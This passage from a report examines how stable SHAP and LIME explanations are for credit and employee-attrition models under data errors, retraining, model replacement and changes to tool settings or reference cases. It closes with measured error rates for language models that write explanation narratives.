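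The most relevant errors are the ones a lender or employer has already found. When an applicant disputes an entry or a loan officer corrects an income after seeing a payslip, a lender that keeps the record from before and after the correction can run the model and the explanation tool on both versions. It can then count how often the first reason changed, how often a reason dropped off the list and how often one changed direction. It could start with last year's corrections. The errors in this sample would be real, though it would miss those that nobody noticed, and disputed entries are probably worse than typical ones.

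## How far do reasons shift when the model is retrained or replaced?

Lenders and employers retrain their models as new records come in, and sometimes replace one kind of model with another. The new model may be as accurate as the old one and give a person the same score, but for different reasons. This happened to the invented technician, whose first reason changed from overtime to pay while his predicted risk of leaving stayed at 0.62. Adding small errors to his record might not have revealed the problem, because that test uses only one model.

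### Why equally accurate models give different reasons

Take again the personnel file with two overtime entries, one from the time clock and one from payroll, and suppose that the two figures almost always agree. One model adds the two figures, a second doubles the time-clock figure and ignores payroll, and a third does the reverse. All three treat pay the same way. For an employee who works a lot of overtime, the attributions might be:

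| Model | Overtime (time clock) | Overtime (payroll) | Pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds both figures | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Doubles the time-clock figure | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Doubles the payroll figure | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The three models give the same score to this employee and nearly the same scores to everyone else, so accuracy tests can't show which one to prefer. But the first reason is pay in one model and overtime in the other two.

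The model a training program produces can depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain how this happens in boosted models, which often train each tree on a random part of the records. If the time-clock figure happens to separate leavers from stayers slightly better in the first sample, the first tree splits on it. Later trees fit the remaining errors, and the payroll figure has little left to explain. With a different random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices), the first tree could split on the payroll figure instead.

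In a calculation for an idealized boosted model, the leading feature of a correlated pair receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.95, that is about ten times as much. The lead was much smaller in a simulation with real trees. The model used the leading feature 2.2 times as often as the other when each tree had one split, 1.3 times as often when trees were three splits deep, and 2.0 times as often when they were six deep. A random forest trains its trees independently, so neither feature keeps an early advantage and the two attributions end up nearly equal. Their order can still change, but the attribution values show that the features are nearly tied.

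### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that when models disagree in this way, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. Under their strict definitions, a faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution. A stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

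The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, at least one model gives the first a larger attribution and at least one gives the second a larger attribution. Researchers call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must place one of the two overtime figures above the other, say the time clock figure above the payroll figure. If the ranking is stable, that order is the same for every model. But at least one model gives the payroll figure the larger attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

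This result follows almost directly from the assumption that models rank features in conflicting orders, since one fixed list can't match them all. The practical question is when such conflicts occur. Caraker and colleagues show that they must occur if two features play interchangeable roles in producing the outcome, and if the training program involves chance and treats features alike. Each order then comes up half the time. Correlation alone is not enough, although the paper's subtitle mentions only collinearity (strong correlation between features). If one of two correlated features predicts default much better than the other, good models will generally agree on which comes first.

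The theorem also concerns a feature's average importance across many people, not its importance for the one applicant who receives a refusal letter. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual attributions are, on average, at least as unstable as importance averaged across people. Many applicants may still have stable reasons because one feature in their record is extreme.

A lender could make its feature ranking repeatable by fixing the random seed, but this works only until the data change. On a medical dataset with 435 pairs of features, Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained 50 models, each on a different random 80 percent of the records. They call a pair unstable if more than 10 percent of the models put the two features in the less common order. They found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when they kept the records the same and varied the seed.

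### Correlated features in credit data

The same researchers tested several credit datasets, with very different results:

| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Job and telephone | Above 0.3 | 40% |
| Simulated borrowers | Credit score and years employed | 0.92 | 12% |
| Simulated borrowers | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated borrowers | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |
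| Lending Club | Age and length of credit history | 0.86 | None found |

The correlation between two features is a poor guide to their flip rate. In the Lending Club data, which cover 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues open their paper with a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio each come first about half the time, but the flip rate for that pair in their simulation was only 8 percent.

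The 40 percent figure for German Credit is rough because it comes from five models. It also concerns two features outside the four most important, so few refusal letters would mention them. A change in the order of the second and third most important features, the loan's duration and amount, would affect more people. Their average attributions were 0.44 and 0.43. In a broader test on the same data, 47 of the 190 pairs of features were unstable.

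In a simulation, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on 10,000 artificial loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and commission. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the first reason given for refusal depended on which model the lender used. Salary and bonus changed places most often. A lender that reported both as "income" would have given the same reason either way, so grouping related features, as Nair and colleagues recommend, would remove much of this instability.

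Grouping is harder to justify for the technician. Overtime and pay are often correlated because employers pay for overtime, but a manager who sees "overtime and pay" at the top of the list still doesn't know whether to cut the technician's hours or give him a raise. Grouping features is useful only if the same response would address all of them.

### Testing pairs of features and averaging over models

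Caraker and colleagues propose a quick screening test that needs only one boosted model. It compares two features by the share of trees that use each, and flags the pair if the shares differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. Suppose 40 percent of a model's 100 trees use the time-clock figure and 35 percent use payroll. Because the trees depend on one another, at a typical learning rate they count as only about 74 independent trees. The difference is about 0.6 standard errors, so the test flags the pair.

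On the medical dataset, 46 of the 49 pairs the test flagged were unstable, but it caught only 27 percent of all unstable pairs. On German Credit, about a third of the flags were false alarms. Because the test can miss so many unstable pairs, the absence of flags doesn't show that a single model's SHAP values are reliable, contrary to the advice of Caraker and colleagues.

Their fuller test requires at least five models with different seeds. For each model, the analyst subtracts one feature's attribution from the other's, and then calculates

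$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference, *s* its standard deviation and *M* the number of models. They use it for average importance, but the arithmetic also works for one person. Suppose the technician's employer trains five models on January's records, and his overtime attribution minus his pay attribution comes to 0.12, −0.14, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.09. The average is 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.104, so *Z* is 0.43. This is far below 1.96, so the employer can't say which reason comes first.

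A high *Z* shows that the average order is clear, but the employer normally uses one model, which may have the opposite order. By Caraker and colleagues' own formula, a pair that just reaches a *Z* of 1.96 with five models would be reversed in about 19 percent of single models. With 25 models, this rises to about 35 percent, because a larger set can detect a smaller average difference. Their guideline gives about 2.5 percent, which is far too low in both cases. The flip rate itself is a better guide for anyone who relies on a single model.

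Their remedy for unstable pairs, called DASH, is to average the absolute SHAP values of many models, usually 25, and report a tie when the average doesn't separate two features. To reduce the chance of a reversed order to 5 percent, they calculate that the number of models must be at least

$$M_{\min} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true average difference and σ its standard deviation from model to model. Using the technician's figures as estimates, the employer would need 73 models. For a difference that small, reporting a tie makes more sense.

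Averaging also changes what the list describes. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors that their system actually scored. If the deployed model ignores payroll overtime, an average that gives it weight is stable but inaccurate for that model. A lender could avoid this by deploying the average of the 25 models. The list would then describe the system that made the decision, because the SHAP values of an averaged model equal the average of the individual models' SHAP values, provided that all the models use the same units and reference cases. The lender would have to keep the plus and minus signs of the SHAP values, which DASH discards.

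### Measuring agreement among several lists

Studies of retraining usually compare more than two lists at once. Suppose three equally accurate attrition models rank four features for the same employee:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Commute | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Length of service | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

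*Sequential rank agreement* averages the variances in the last column. Despite its name, a higher value means less agreement, and 0 means the lists are identical. The analyst chooses a depth and averages only the features ranked within that depth in at least one list. At a depth of 1, these are overtime and pay, and the result is 0.67. With all four features, it is 0.42.

*Kendall's W* runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings):

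$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of lists, *n* the number of features, and *S* the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. The totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, so *S* is 35 and *W* is 0.78.

A third option is to calculate Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of lists. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The three correlations are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.67. This average and Kendall's *W* can each be calculated from the other, and with many lists they are almost equal.

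Measures that cover every feature can overstate how stable the lists would seem to a reader. If the models had 16 more features that always ranked fifth to twentieth in the same order, *W* would rise from 0.78 to 0.998, even though one model in three would still give a different first reason.

The *coefficient of variation* uses the attributions themselves. It is the standard deviation of a feature's importance across models, divided by the average importance. If overtime's importance is 0.20, 0.07 and 0.15 in three models, the coefficient is 0.47. As with CIES, very small attributions can distort the result.

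### One hundred models of the same cardholders

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested how much the random seed matters when the settings stay the same by training 100 XGBoost models on a public dataset of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models performed almost equally well, each with a 77.4 to 78.1 percent chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

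Lin and Wang ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. Kendall's *W* was 0.98 for all 79 features, 0.93 for the top five and 0.34 for six features of middling importance. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four, while an indicator for one repayment status ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. Lin and Wang suggest that the models use important features for the early splits whatever the seed, while middling features are almost equally useful, so a small change can alter which is used first.

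The contrast is real, but both figures need qualifying. The 0.98 is high largely because some features always rank low. Lin and Wang chose the six mid-ranked features because their ranks varied most, so a low *W* was to be expected.

A feature that ranks 15th at best could still appear in a letter that gives four reasons. Many of the 79 features are yes-or-no indicators, some of them for rare conditions such as being eight months behind on a payment. An indicator for a rare condition has little average importance because it applies to so few people, but it could be the main reason for refusing someone it applies to. Lin and Wang compared only average rankings, so their results don't show how often an individual's first reason changed.

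They recommend keeping unstable features out of explanations for customers. A US lender can't simply leave out a feature that was a principal reason for a refusal, but it could group that feature with related ones or build a model that relies on it less.

In Caraker and colleagues' test on the same dataset, the bills from two consecutive months had a correlation of 0.95, and the pair still had a flip rate of 16 percent with 25 models. Grouping would work well here, because a cardholder would hardly care which month's bill ranked higher.

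### Retraining on different borrowers

A lender that retrains its model usually has new borrowers in its data, whereas changing the seed leaves the borrowers the same. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) simulated this in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* by drawing repeated samples from four public credit datasets with 1,000 to 112,915 borrowers. They set aside 300 borrowers from each dataset and drew 25 training samples at each of eight default rates from 1 to 30 percent. They trained a model on each sample and used SHAP and LIME to explain its scores for the same 300 people. They measured the stability of these explanations with the coefficient of variation and sequential rank agreement.

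The design comes from Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), who found that explanations of random forests and XGBoost models became less stable as defaults became rarer. Ballegeer and colleagues added logistic regression, neural networks and a cost-sensitive version of each kind of model. An ordinary model gives all errors of the same kind equal weight. A cost-sensitive model weights each error by the money it loses, so errors on large loans matter more. Approving a borrower who defaults costs 75 percent of the loan, while refusing a good borrower costs the lost profit, adjusted for what the lender could expect from lending to someone else.

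The cost-sensitive models had significantly less stable explanations than the ordinary ones, particularly when defaults were rare. Ballegeer and colleagues present this as a trade-off for lower costs, but how much a lender gains depends on the measure. The cost-sensitive version of XGBoost saved 49.1 percent of the cost of treating all applicants alike, compared with 47.5 percent for the ordinary version. It did much better on the expected-cost measure it was trained to minimize, but was worse at distinguishing defaulters from other borrowers. A lender that cares mainly about the savings percentage would be accepting less stable explanations for a gain of only 1.6 percentage points.

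A plausible explanation for the instability is that a few large loans dominate the training. If one sample includes a default on a very large loan and the next doesn't, the model may learn different patterns. This would also explain why the problem grows when defaults are rare.

The effect of rarity itself is harder to interpret because Ballegeer and colleagues kept the sample size constant. They chose a size at which a sample with a 30 percent default rate includes every available defaulter, so a sample with a 1 percent rate includes only one in thirty. For the smallest dataset, the corrected German credit data, each 1 percent sample has about seven defaulters among 700 borrowers, and nearly every sample has a different seven. Explanations are bound to vary more as a result. A bank with a million borrowers and a 1 percent default rate has 10,000 defaulters to learn from, so its reasons could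 be much more stable than the experiment suggests. The experiment is closer to the situation of a small lender or a new product.

Both stability measures also give weight to features that few people would notice. The coefficient of variation averages over all features equally. Ballegeer and colleagues calculated sequential rank agreement at a depth of 10, which includes every feature of the largest dataset because it has only ten.

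Caraker and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial data with two groups of correlated features. Of 20 pairs, 7 were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other.

### Replacing one kind of model with another

A lender that moves from logistic regression to a tree ensemble should expect larger changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble on 24 datasets, including German Credit. It used only cases where all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction. The average rank correlation between SHAP lists was 0.68 for pairs of tree ensembles and 0.42 for a tree ensemble paired with logistic regression. Across all pairs of models, 35.4 percent of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, and 76.8 percent had at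 least one difference in the top three features.

Part of this difference is legitimate. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, a feature's attribution depends only on its weight and on how far the person's value is from the average. In a tree ensemble, it can also depend on the person's other features. Sudjianto and Burakov's borrower who uses 85 percent of her credit might therefore be penalized less for it under the tree ensemble if she has a fifteen-year record without late payments. If the lender chose trees to make that distinction, the reasons ought to change. Thackshanaramana proves that when features interact in producing the outcome, the gap between the two kinds of model persists however much data they are trained on.

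Two models could predict the same outcome for a person even if one estimated the risk at 0.55 and the other at 0.95. Logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, averaging 79.2 percent compared with 81.8 to 82.7 percent for the tree ensembles. Some of the disagreement in reasons may therefore come from real differences in how the models scored people.

In a second experiment, Thackshanaramana trained pairs of XGBoost models on the same records with different seeds. The explanations matched perfectly within each pair, and Thackshanaramana concludes that training variation explains none of the disagreement. A simpler explanation is that the seed had no effect. The models used default settings, which don't sample records or features at random, and Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produces identical rankings for every seed without such sampling. Lin and Wang turned on random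 sampling, and their rankings changed.

To identify the people whose reasons are most likely to change, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, *R(x)*. For a person *x* and *k* models that make the same prediction, it is the average rank correlation between their lists of attributions:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the list from model *i* and ρ is Spearman's correlation. Thackshanaramana considers an explanation stable enough to report if the score is above 0.7 and tentative if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, no single explanation should count as definitive. The three invented attrition models above would give a score of 0.67 for the employee in that example.

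Thackshanaramana calculated the score from four models and checked it against a fifth. Explanations scoring above 0.7 agreed with the fifth model 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent for those scoring below 0.5. This is encouraging, but the cut-offs came from the same data, and Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees.

The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. With all five, the average correlation in the study was 0.57, which counts as tentative. Leaving out logistic regression raises it to 0.68, just short of stable. A lender that wants to know how much routine retraining will change its reasons should compare retrained versions of its own model. Including other kinds of model makes sense if the lender is still choosing among them.

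A low correlation can also be a false alarm. Suppose two models with 20 features agree exactly on the top three but put the other 17 in random order. Their correlation would average about 0.39, well below the cut-off of 0.5, yet a letter listing the top three reasons would be the same under both models. The lender should check the top reasons separately before sending such a case to a human reviewer.

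### Reasons that drift over time

Repeated retraining can substantially change a model's list of reasons. In an experiment with artificial data, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times, adding 5 percent noise to the data each time. The rank correlation with the first list fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the thirty-first, then rose to 0.42 by the last. For a company that retrains every quarter, ten rounds would take two and a half years. But the noise in the experiment kept accumulating, while a real company replaces old records with new ones that are usually no worse. The experiment shows that drift can build up, but not how quickly it builds up in a real lender's or employer's data.

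Real drift is also harder to judge, because some of it is appropriate. If unemployment rises, a short employment history may become a better predictor of default, and its place in the list of reasons should change.

To separate such changes from chance, a company can first retrain the old model on the old records with several seeds or samples and see how much the reasons vary. In the technician's case, one of the five models trained on January's records put pay 0.14 ahead of overtime, exactly as April's report did. The switch in April was therefore not evidence that he or the workforce had changed. If all five models had put overtime well ahead, the switch would have been a good reason to look for a change in the new data.

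Most of this evidence comes from credit. Ballegeer and colleagues used only credit data, as did Lin and Wang, and none of Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets is about employees leaving. An employer could well see larger shifts than a big lender because it has fewer records. If 16 percent of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year, the data gains about 40 leavers each quarter. A wave of resignations in one department could then change what the model learns about everyone else.

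## How much do the reasons depend on the explanation tool and its settings?

The first reason in a refusal letter can change even when the lender's model and the applicant's record and score stay the same. This can happen when someone reruns the explanation tool, switches to another tool, compares the applicant with different people or has a language model write the letter. Some of these steps change the first reason more often than replacing the lender's model would.

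### Running the same tool twice

Each time LIME runs, it generates new artificial cases similar to the person's, so it fits a slightly different line. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two ways to measure how much this changes the explanation.

The *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) is the share of listed features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose three runs each list three reasons for an employee's risk of leaving. The first and third runs list overtime, pay and commute, while the second lists overtime, pay and length of service. One pair of runs shares all three features and the other two pairs share two each, so the VSI is (3 + 2 + 2)/9, or 78 percent. The order of the reasons does not affect the VSI.

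The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) compares the slopes from two runs by counting how often their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. A poorly fitting line has wide intervals, which overlap easily, so a high CSI can mean that LIME estimated the slopes too imprecisely to tell them apart.

Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on one borrower from an Italian loan dataset. A boosted model using 20 features had correctly classed the borrower as a good payer. The explanations were consistent with suitable settings, but differed greatly from run to run when two settings were poorly chosen. One of these controls how quickly a made-up case loses weight as it gets further from the borrower. A test on one borrower doesn't establish how common the problem is, but running LIME ten times and computing both indices took only about ten seconds on a laptop.

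If LIME's distance setting counts only very close cases, the line depends on the few that happen to fall nearby. Including more distant cases makes the line steadier, but it then partly describes people unlike the borrower. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable setting at which the line still fits the model's outputs adequately. A lender could also fix LIME's random seed to make every run identical, but the list of reasons would still depend on one arbitrary draw.

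SHAP can vary between runs too. Versions that work with any model fill in "unknown" features from a sample of other people's records, called the background data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each person's score five times with the same model, drawing a new background of 100 records each time. These are the results for a neural network on two credit datasets:

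| | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a person's usual first feature came first | 96–97% | 70% |
| Pairs of runs whose top three features differed substantially | 28% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, two runs ranked different features first for the same person 42.9 percent of the time. The attributions barely changed, so a measure of their size would have made the explanations look stable.

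The 42.9 percent may be too high for refusal letters. Few borrowers in Give Me Some Credit default, so most have a low estimated risk and small attributions. These attributions lie close together, so a slight change can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues averaged over everyone, but only refused applicants get a letter, and refused applicants probably have larger attributions. Their reasons can still change, though. In one example from German Credit, the model confidently predicts a bad risk, but two runs list entirely different top three reasons.

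A popular shortcut replaces the background records with a few typical ones found by a clustering method called k-means. Repeated runs then agree with each other much more, but often on different reasons from those the full background data gives. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the lists produced this way had a substantially different top three from a list computed with the full background data, compared with 6 percent of lists produced with 100 randomly chosen records.

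A larger random sample is a better remedy. Quadrupling the number of records roughly halves the random error but takes about four times as long. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender could explain every refusal several times. If the lender's model is a tree ensemble, it can avoid the random error by computing exact SHAP values against a fixed background.

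Explanation tools that use random sampling can give different reasons each time they run, even when the data and model stay the same. Anyone using such a tool to test the effect of data errors or retraining needs to measure this variation too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this when testing how grouping numerical features into bins affects explanations. It first compares repeated runs on unchanged data, then counts a later change as large only if it exceeds 95 percent of the changes between those repeated runs.

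### SHAP and LIME on the same loans

Switching explanation tools changes the reasons more than rerunning the same tool does. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to the same model of 32,581 loan applications and ranked the features by average importance. The two tools shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

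Even an overlap of eight out of ten features is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the model had only 17 features and two random lists of ten would share about six on average. Two random lists of three would share at least one feature almost half the time. Pratama and Tseng also averaged SHAP results over 100 applicants and LIME results over 50, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of applicants.

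The tools overlapped less on German Credit. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME shared six of its top ten features with several versions of SHAP. It also rates LIME as the most stable tool on that dataset, but Văduva and colleagues found LIME less stable than SHAP when the data contained small errors. The two studies measured stability differently, so a lender shouldn't rely on a general claim that one tool is more stable.

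Some conclusions hold whichever tool the lender uses. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on German loan data, one that is exact for trees and one that uses sampling. All three agree on the effects of the loan's length and amount, having no checking account, and having savings below 100 marks. Their results for age differ. In LIME and the exact SHAP values, being young raises the risk and being middle-aged or older mostly lowers it, while the sampled SHAP values show little effect beyond the youngest group.

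Two tools can give different reasons without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to an applicant's risk for each standard deviation her card utilization is above average, and 0.04 for each standard deviation her credit history is shorter than average. Her utilization is 0.1 standard deviations above average, and her history is 2 standard deviations shorter than average.

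| Feature | SHAP value | LIME slope |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Short credit history | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.04 |

SHAP ranks credit history first because the applicant differs most from other applicants on it. LIME ranks utilization first because the score is more sensitive to it. The tools disagree even though the model is very simple and neither has made an error. For a refusal letter, the SHAP value is closer to what the law requires, since her utilization is almost average and did little to lower her score.

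Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five attribution methods, including a new one of his own. On artificial data, he could work out which features should matter for each case and by how much. Each dataset had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's list and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Linear data | Nonlinear data | Data with interactions |
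|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The three methods other than SHAP and LIME all start from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with each feature. LIME fits straight lines, so as one would expect, it did well when the true relationship was a straight line and poorly otherwise. No method came close to the correct order on the harder data.

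Katakam's conclusion that no single method dominates comes from a different test on two real datasets, one of incomes and one of 30,000 credit card accounts. He replaced each method's most important features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. The five methods performed almost equally. But this test could hardly have separated them on the card data, where the original model was right 77.4 percent of the time. About 78 percent of those cardholders did not default, so predicting repayment for everyone would have done at least as well. The test also measures only average importance, and the whole benchmark ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The benchmark gives a lender some reason to avoid LIME for models with strong interactions, but little basis for choosing among the other methods.

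### Compared with whom?

A lender that uses SHAP still has to choose the reference case. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compared one applicant from the Give Me Some Credit dataset with all applicants, with defaulters only and with good payers only, and the importance of her features depended on the comparison group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argued that the choice should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer. A refused applicant presumably wants to know how she differs from accepted applicants.

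Nair and colleagues developed a method for this purpose in 2022, using a technique called baseline Shapley. Baseline Shapley replaces the background data with a single accepted record, real or constructed, and divides the gap between the two scores. With two features, the contribution of the first is

$$E_1 = \frac{[f(d_1, d_2) - f(a_1, d_2)] + [f(d_1, a_2) - f(a_1, a_2)]}{2}$$

where *d* stands for the declined applicant's values and *a* for the accepted one's. The first bracket switches feature 1 while feature 2 stays at the declined applicant's value, and the second does the same with feature 2 at the accepted applicant's value.

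In an invented model, the log-odds of default are −4 + 2*u* + 0.5*n* + *un*, where *u* is card utilization and *n* is the number of late payments. The lender refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 10 percent.

| Person | Utilization | Late payments | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 90% | 2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Average applicant | 50% | 0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Applicant who narrowly passed | 40% | 1 | −2.3 | 9% |

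Compare the refused applicant with the average one first. Raising utilization from 50 to 90 percent adds 1.6 to the log-odds of someone with two late payments and 0.8 to those of someone with none, so utilization accounts for 1.2. The same calculation for late payments gives 2.8 and 2.0, which average 2.4. Repeating both steps with the applicant who narrowly passed produces a different first reason:

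| Reference case | Utilization | Late payments | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 1.20 | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Applicant who narrowly passed | 1.75 | 1.15 | 2.90 |

Each row adds up exactly to the gap in log-odds. Late payments contribute most in the first row because the average applicant has none. The applicant who narrowly passed also has a late payment, so utilization accounts for more of the difference in the second row.

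Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference case to the lender. Lenders commonly use a record with the best or nearly the best value of every feature, though Nair and colleagues think medians or other percentiles are more reasonable. The lender could instead use the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed, which shows her the smallest change that would have been enough, or the nearest passing point she could reach by changing only what she controls. But these points differ between applicants, which makes the policy harder to explain.

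For their own example, which uses simulated credit card customers, Nair and colleagues set every feature to its 75th percentile. One refused applicant has an 86 percent risk of default. When the method treats all ten features separately, her top reasons are accounts 30 days late (31 percent of the gap), the amount past due (29 percent) and a short credit history (27 percent), so a letter with three reasons would mention late payment twice. When they group related features, late payment accounts for 76 percent and credit history for 30 percent. (The total exceeds 100 percent because her balances count in her favour.) The share for credit history rose even though it is in a group of its own, so the way a lender groups some features can also affect the others.

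Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of reference case changes the first reason. They simulated credit records, grouped the features into six blocks, such as revolving credit and late payments, and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose those 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted them into the same leaf. Switching between the two methods changed the block ranked first for 32 percent of refused applicants.

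Changing the model mattered much less in the same simulation. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced their boosted model with one from another software library and kept the reference cases fixed, the leading block stayed the same for 94 to 97 percent of applicants. All of these models had plenty of training data and fitted it well, so the comparison is weak evidence about a small lender. Still, it suggests a lender could work hard to make its model stable and then lose much of the benefit by changing the reference cases.

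One of their cases shows how large the effect can be. The applicant uses 53 percent of her credit limit and has a recent, serious late payment. The contributions below are in log-odds:

| Block | Compared with random near-passers | Compared with similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All other blocks | −0.44 | 0.01 |
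| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group uses as much of its credit as she does, so revolving credit can't explain the difference. Everyone in the similar group has paid late at some point, but on average they use only 27 percent of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

Each column adds up to its total, apart from rounding. Sudjianto and Burakov note that this confirms the method has accounted for the whole gap between the applicant and the chosen group, but doesn't show that the group was the right one or which feature within a block the letter should name. The method also evaluates records that mix one person's blocks with another's, and nobody checked whether such mixtures are plausible.

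An exact total also doesn't guarantee that a reason will make sense to the applicant. This woman's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet length of credit history counts against her in the first column. Sudjianto and Burakov designed their simulation so that a short credit history lowers the risk of people who use a lot of credit. A letter citing the length of her credit history would accurately reflect the model but would probably confuse her.

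Employers face the same choice of comparison group. The invented technician's overtime stands out when the tool compares him with the whole workforce. If it compared him with other technicians who work nearly as many hours, overtime would contribute little and pay could be the top reason. His manager might reasonably want either comparison, but she needs to know which one the tool used, and it should use the same one every quarter.

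### When a language model writes the explanation

Some lenders and researchers now use a language model to turn the attributions into a paragraph for the applicant or loan officer. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked its output. Their system combines the SHAP and LIME results, passes the four leading features to a small language model and prompts it for two or three sentences without jargon.

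Pratama and Tseng first measured how consistent each feature's direction was by counting how many of 100 applicants had the more common sign. Loan size as a share of income had its more common sign for 79 percent of them, and income for only 53 percent. They describe the direction for income as close to a coin flip and treat it as evidence of instability.

That interpretation goes too far, because the 100 applicants are different people and SHAP compares each of them with an average. In a perfectly stable model where higher income always lowers risk, income would count in favour of people who earn more than average and against those who earn less. If about half the applicants fell on each side, the usual sign would apply to about half of them. The 53 percent does show that a general statement such as "income raises the risk" is useless, and that the direction given in a letter has to come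 from the applicant's own attributions.

Averaging the magnitudes of SHAP and LIME attributions can hide disagreement about whether a feature helped or hurt. Suppose SHAP gives income an attribution of +0.06 and LIME gives it −0.06. The average magnitude is 0.06, which makes income look like a solid reason, while the signed average is zero. Pratama and Tseng say their system averages magnitudes. The language model's prompt still included whether each leading feature raised or lowered the risk, but not how far SHAP and LIME agreed on that.

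Pratama and Tseng then audited a single narrative, so their study provides no error rate. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put his risk of default at 94 percent. The narrative made four checkable claims about whether a factor raised or lowered his predicted risk, and three were backwards. It described his age, his income and the purpose of the loan as raising the risk, when all three had lowered it. It omitted the loan amount, by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on common beliefs about credit, such as that business ventures are risky.

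*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* supplies the missing rates. Five language models each described the top three SHAP features for 100 people with unfavourable predictions in German Credit, and for 100 more in a survey of Saudi private-sector employees, some of whom had left their jobs. This is how often each model stated a feature's direction correctly:

| Language model | German Credit | Saudi employees |
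|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| gpt-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 81.0% | 92.3% |
| ministral-14b | 67.8% | 71.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 60.5% | 64.0% |

Even small error rates add up because each narrative covers three features. If errors were independent, about 6 percent of the best model's credit letters would contain at least one wrong direction, compared with about 20 percent of gpt-4.1's and 78 percent of gpt-4o-mini's. The more expensive models did better, so newer models may well make fewer mistakes than any of these five.

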